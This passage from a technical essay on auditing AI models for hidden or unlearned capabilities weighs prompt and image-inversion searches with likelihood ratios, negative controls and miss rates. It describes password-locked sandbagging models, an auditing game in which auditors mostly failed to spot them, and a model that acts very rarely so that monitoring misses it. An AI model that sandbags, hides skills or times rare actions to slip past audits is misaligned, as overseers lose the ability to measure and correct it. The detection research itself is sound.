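The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the search's hit rate divided by its false-positive rate. The auditor multiplies it by the starting odds to get the new odds. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 3/4.

In the Van Gogh experiments, TINA, the first inversion method by Xiang and colleagues, "recovered" 60% of the target pictures from an untrained network. Even if TINA always succeeded on models that know Van Gogh's style, the likelihood ratio would be at most 1/0.60, or 1.67. An auditor who starts out 50% confident that a model knows the style can therefore be at most 1.67/2.67, or about 63%, confident after TINA succeeds on one picture. Plain DDIM inversion of Taylor Swift's picture has a false-positive rate of 86%, so the limit from the same starting point is 54%.

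TINA+ succeeded on none of the 50 pictures in the untrained network. Dividing by zero would make a single success conclusive, which 50 trials can't justify. A cautious auditor can instead use the highest false-positive rate r that is still compatible with the result at the 95% level:

(1 − r)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so r ≈ 5.8%

On models with Van Gogh's style erased, TINA+ succeeded on 66.8% of pictures on average. The likelihood ratio is 0.668/0.058, or 11.5, so one success raises a prior probability of 50% to about 92%.

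The hit rate in this calculation comes from erased models, but whether those models still contain the style is what the search is meant to determine. Running TINA+ on the original Stable Diffusion would give a better figure. Using erased models probably makes the result too low, if anything, because any model that had really lost the style would lower the average hit rate.

A more serious problem is that the untrained network stands in for a working image generator that lacks only Van Gogh. The false-positive rate of such a generator is unknown, and the answer depends heavily on it:

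| Assumed false-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability after one success |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 11.5 | 92% |
| 20% | 3.3 | 77% |
| 40% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 60% | 1.1 | 53% |

More successes don't remove this doubt. If a generator can draw any picture from a detailed enough seed, it will succeed on a second picture for the same reason as on the first. The two successes would have to be independent for the ratio to rise to 11.5², or about 132, and the probability to exceed 99%.

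The number of attempts matters too. TINA+ starts by adding random noise, so an auditor could run it five times on the same picture and report a success if any run worked. If the runs were independent, the hit rate would rise to almost 100%, but the false-positive rate could rise from 5.8% to 26%. One reported success would then raise a prior probability of 50% to only about 79%. The negative control therefore needs as many attempts as the audit.

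The starting odds also affect the result. With a ratio of 11.5, one successful search raises an auditor's probability from 10% to 56%, or from 90% to 99%. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* illustrates the danger of starting too high. One of the five models audited, Yew, was a small Llama model padded with layers that did nothing, to make it look larger. The auditors expected it to perform better than it could and put the probability that it was deliberately underperforming at 95%, though the rules of the game encouraged extreme answers.

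### Choosing a negative control

A model that fails ordinary tests can't serve as a negative control, because it may be hiding the capability. The auditing game's organisers faced this problem when preparing the honest models. They required these models to score within five percentage points of the originals, because nobody can reliably verify that a weakened model has lost an ability. An auditor has to know from how a control was built that it lacks the knowledge.

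The common controls rule out different explanations for a success:

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | The search can carry the target through a network that has learned nothing | A trained model might assemble the target from other things it has learned |
| Model retrained without the data | General ability plus hints from the search are enough | The two models may differ for other reasons, such as chance in training |
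| Random target | The search can force any output at all | Fluent text and realistic pictures may be much easier to force |
| Text from after training | The search can force any fluent text | The new text may be harder to predict than the old |
| Held-out questions | The prompt stores the answers to particular questions | The prompt may teach the model what answers usually look like |

Searching for a prompt that produces a random string is most informative when the search succeeds. Chen and colleagues produced random strings with soft prompts, so the same attack's success on a biography is not evidence that the model memorized it. A failure on random strings is less reassuring. It is almost guaranteed for short hard prompts, which are made of actual tokens, because there are far fewer of them than there are longer random strings.

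A model retrained without the data is the closest match to one that has truly forgotten it, but it is also the most expensive control to build. Held-out questions cost almost nothing, so there is little reason to omit them, but they test the prompt rather than the model. An auditor still needs a model without the knowledge to check whether the prompt raises that model's score too.

Even a good control can't always show whether a model was trained on a particular text. Chen and colleagues point out that training with and without a record can sometimes produce the same final model. No search could then reveal whether the record was used, and the developer would have to prove that it had followed the right deletion procedure.

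The success rates were no help, so they also looked for evidence in the soft prompts themselves. They trained a classifier to distinguish single-vector prompts collected from models that had trained on TOFU's invented authors from those collected from models that had not. The classifier learned to separate its training examples, but it could not reliably classify prompts from unlearned models.

### Weighing a failure

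For a failed search, the likelihood ratio is

P(failure | K) / P(failure | not K) = miss rate / (1 − false-positive rate)

The miss rate is the share of searches that fail even though the model has the capability. In the Van Gogh figures, TINA+ has a miss rate of 33.2%, and it fails 94.2% of the time when the model lacks the capability. One failed run therefore gives a ratio of 0.332/0.942, or 0.35, which lowers a 50% probability that the model has the capability to 26%. A search with a 90% miss rate would lower it only to about 49%.

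Researchers can measure the miss rate by planting capabilities in password-locked models and counting how many an auditor without the password fails to recover. The auditor's method must not depend on the password at any stage. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) needed examples of honest behaviour to compare with the locked behaviour. The password would have produced them, but an evaluator who had it would not need the method. The paper instead generated the examples by writing the beginning of the model's answer, which partly recovers the skill.

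Estimating how often a search misses hidden capabilities requires many models with planted ones. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) used eleven password-locked models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to test a method that alters internal values. If a prompt search unlocked all eleven, its true miss rate could still be as high as 24% at 95% confidence, since 0.76¹¹ is about 0.05. Showing that the rate is below 5% with the same confidence would take 59 models with no misses. The auditing game included only ten models across its two rounds, four of them sandbagging, and its organisers say this was too few to estimate detection rates.

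The planted locks also need to resemble the ones an auditor is likely to meet. The two locked models in the final round of the game had different kinds of locks. Cedar's password was a string of special tokens that the original model's training had not used, placed before the system prompt. Oak did badly on hacking exercises when the list of available tools had its usual four-space indent and better with a two-space indent. A search that bans special tokens can't find Cedar's password, and a search that only adds text after the question can't change Oak's indentation. Either search might still find another string that works, but an auditor could infer little about either model from the search's miss rate on simple text passwords.

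The organisers warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they developed in training. If so, a miss rate measured on planted locks would understate how often a search misses real sandbagging.

An audit can also miss a capability because nobody ran the right test. The auditors had 80 hours of staff time for the round in which they could retrain the models, and they ran out of time before trying the method on Oak's hacking exercises. The organisers later found that training on one demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so the training evidently did more than restore the hidden capability, and the size of such a gain is a poor measure of how much capability was hidden.

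The format of the test can matter as well. Feng and colleagues unlearned one model with multiple-choice questions and another with ordinary documents, then retrained both on each type of material. Knowledge tended to return after fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. An auditor who doesn't know which format the developer used may choose the wrong one and report a failure that is due more to the format than to the model.

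Running several searches helps less if they tend to fail on the same models. If three searches each missed 40% of capabilities independently, all three would miss only 6.4%, but overlapping failures would raise that figure. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in how well their eleven attacks worked, and that attacks with similar algorithms tended to succeed and fail together. An auditor with limited time should therefore combine different kinds of attack, such as a token search and fine-tuning, before adding another version of GCG.

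### When a stronger search overturns a clean result

A failed search shows only that the auditor's method found nothing within the budget used, so a better search can overturn the conclusion without any change to the model. Xiang and colleagues tried five text-prompt attacks on models from which STEREO had erased Taylor Swift, Elon Musk or Adam Lambert. None of the attacks ever recovered any of the three people, but TINA+ recovered Swift in 94% of cases, Musk in 46% and Lambert in 64%. Against another strong defence, AdvUnlearn, the best text attack recovered Van Gogh's style 2% of the time, compared with 68% for TINA+.

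The text attacks were clearly poor evidence that these models could no longer draw the celebrities or the style. It's harder to say how many of the new successes are genuine, because TINA+ starts from the target picture. A stronger search can usually inject more information, so auditors have to measure its false-positive rate again.

Positive results can be challenged for a different reason: a new control can show that the input would also have worked on a model without the knowledge. Later searches can't change the fact that the input worked on the audited model.

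### Whether anyone would reach the capability

A well-controlled search that finds a genuine capability shows only that some input or internal state produces the output. Users might never supply that input, and the model might never reach that state on its own.

Cedar and Oak both have real hidden skills, but Oak's are much easier to unlock. Ordinary users of a chat service usually can't enter reserved special tokens, so they would probably never unlock Cedar's. A programmer could unlock Oak's accidentally by indenting a file differently.

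Some searches bypass the input. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) inserted stored internal values, computed from a password, into locked models. This fully restored the hidden skill, and values computed from a wrong password or an unrelated rare string worked just as well. Values from only the first few tokens of the password restored part of the skill. The experiment shows that the models have the skill, but it doesn't identify the true password or show that typing a wrong one would have the same effect. Like a soft prompt, this method requires access to the weights.

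Che and colleagues defend tests that go beyond what users can do by comparing them to the way engineers design buildings for several times the expected load. The comparison works well for a model that passes, because if the auditor can't recover a capability even by changing the weights, there is less reason to worry about prompts. A model that fails is harder to judge, since a building that collapses under five times its normal load may still be safe to work in. But tampering does give auditors some information about prompts. Che and colleagues used three attacks to predict how well the worst prompt attack would do, and their measure of predictive accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.82 when the three included tampering attacks.

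To find out whether users would trigger a behaviour, an auditor has to estimate how often they would enter an input that produces it. Very rare events can still matter for a popular service. If an ordinary conversation has a one-in-100-million chance of triggering a behaviour, a billion conversations will trigger it about ten times. Those odds don't apply to someone looking for the behaviour on purpose, and once a working text prompt is public, anyone can paste it.

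A model working as an agent also writes much of its own input, such as plans and notes that it reads later, so it could produce a trigger that no user would type. Inversion can identify the trigger, but only running the model on realistic tasks can show how often the model produces it. Even if the trigger never appeared in 10,000 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.03%. A model that could deliberately act less often than that would probably escape notice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists intentionally taking actions very rarely among the capabilities relevant to evading safeguards.

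### What an audit should report

Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose an "injection budget", an estimate of how much information the test could add to the model. They admit that current estimates are crude, since they mostly count the bits available to the attacker. They also recommend reporting results in several answer formats.

These details are useful but not sufficient. A reader also needs the figures for the likelihood ratio and enough information to repeat the search. The following invented report concerns a language model that was made to forget the toy country of Norland:

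| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model still knows facts about Norland |
| Access | Weights and gradients |
| Target output | "The answer is", chosen in advance and containing no facts |
| Search budget | Five runs of 500 steps, with 512 new prompts per step; best run chosen on separate questions |
| Prompt | 20 ordinary tokens before the question, with room for about 300 bits |
| Result | 62% correct on 200 held-out multiple-choice questions, compared with 27% without the prompt |
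| Other format | 41% correct when the model writes its own answers |
| Negative control | The same search on a model trained without text about Norland: 30% multiple-choice, 2% written |
| Miss rate | The search failed on 3 of 20 planted capabilities |
| Reachability | Works as pasted text; never occurred in 10,000 ordinary conversations |

The same search did almost nothing for the control, which is good evidence that the audited model has kept knowledge about Norland, even though the prompt could store the answers to many questions. The written answers show that the result isn't just an effect of choosing between letters. The last row suggests that ordinary users are unlikely to find the prompt, although anyone who has seen it can use it.

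If the search had failed, the miss rate would be the most important row. Three misses out of 20 is 15%, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 34%. The report should also give the number of settings the auditor tried before the final search, since an auditor who tries a hundred settings and reports only the best result is likely to find something by luck.

For an image generator, the report should give the size of the seed instead of the prompt length, along with the seed's likelihood or energy. It should also state whether the auditor supplied the target picture. If so, the auditor also needs to invert a second picture in the same way, one the model can't have learned, as a control.

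### How evaluators test models now

Researchers connected with the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote two studies of input searches on open models, Che and colleagues' comparison of attacks and Feng and colleagues' work on false positives. But none of the ten methods that *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* summarises is a gradient-based search for a prompt. The rules banned gradients in the first round of the final game, and in the second round the auditors used their access to retrain the models.

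Handwritten prompts misled the auditors. They tried solved examples and 16 system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly. Some irrelevant prompts raised honest models' scores as much as sensible ones did. Different honest models responded to different prompts, so the one model the auditors knew to be honest was a poor control for the rest. The auditors judged only one of the five models correctly in the first round and two in the second. An automatic search tries far more prompts, so it would need better controls.

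Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, has sections on the model's internal values and on possible sandbagging in tests of dangerous capabilities. Its detailed table of contents doesn't list inversion. The summary states that monitoring found no instances of sandbagging, but gives no miss rate. It also mentions external testing by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR's findings agreed with Anthropic's assessment that the model poses a low risk from automating AI research. The summary doesn't mention METR using inversion.

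Developers have less need for inversion to get past refusals because they can test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions, which have no safeguards, for some of its evaluations. Outside auditors may not have access to such versions, and removing safeguards wouldn't necessarily reveal a backdoor or a locked skill.

Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes several ways of examining the model's internal activations, such as altering them and translating them into words. These methods start from the model's behaviour and don't search for an input that produces a chosen output. But Anthropic did run the kind of control that inversion needs when it looked for signs that the model recognised a situation as a test. Its researchers found such signs in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits, compared with about 0.3% of roughly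 2,700 turns from real use inside the company. They warn that the rate in real use might be higher in situations where the stakes are as high as in the audits.

Six days after releasing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI published a correction stating that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

None of these accounts describes an evaluator using inversion to decide whether a leading commercial model has a hidden capability, but developers and evaluators may run such searches without publishing them.
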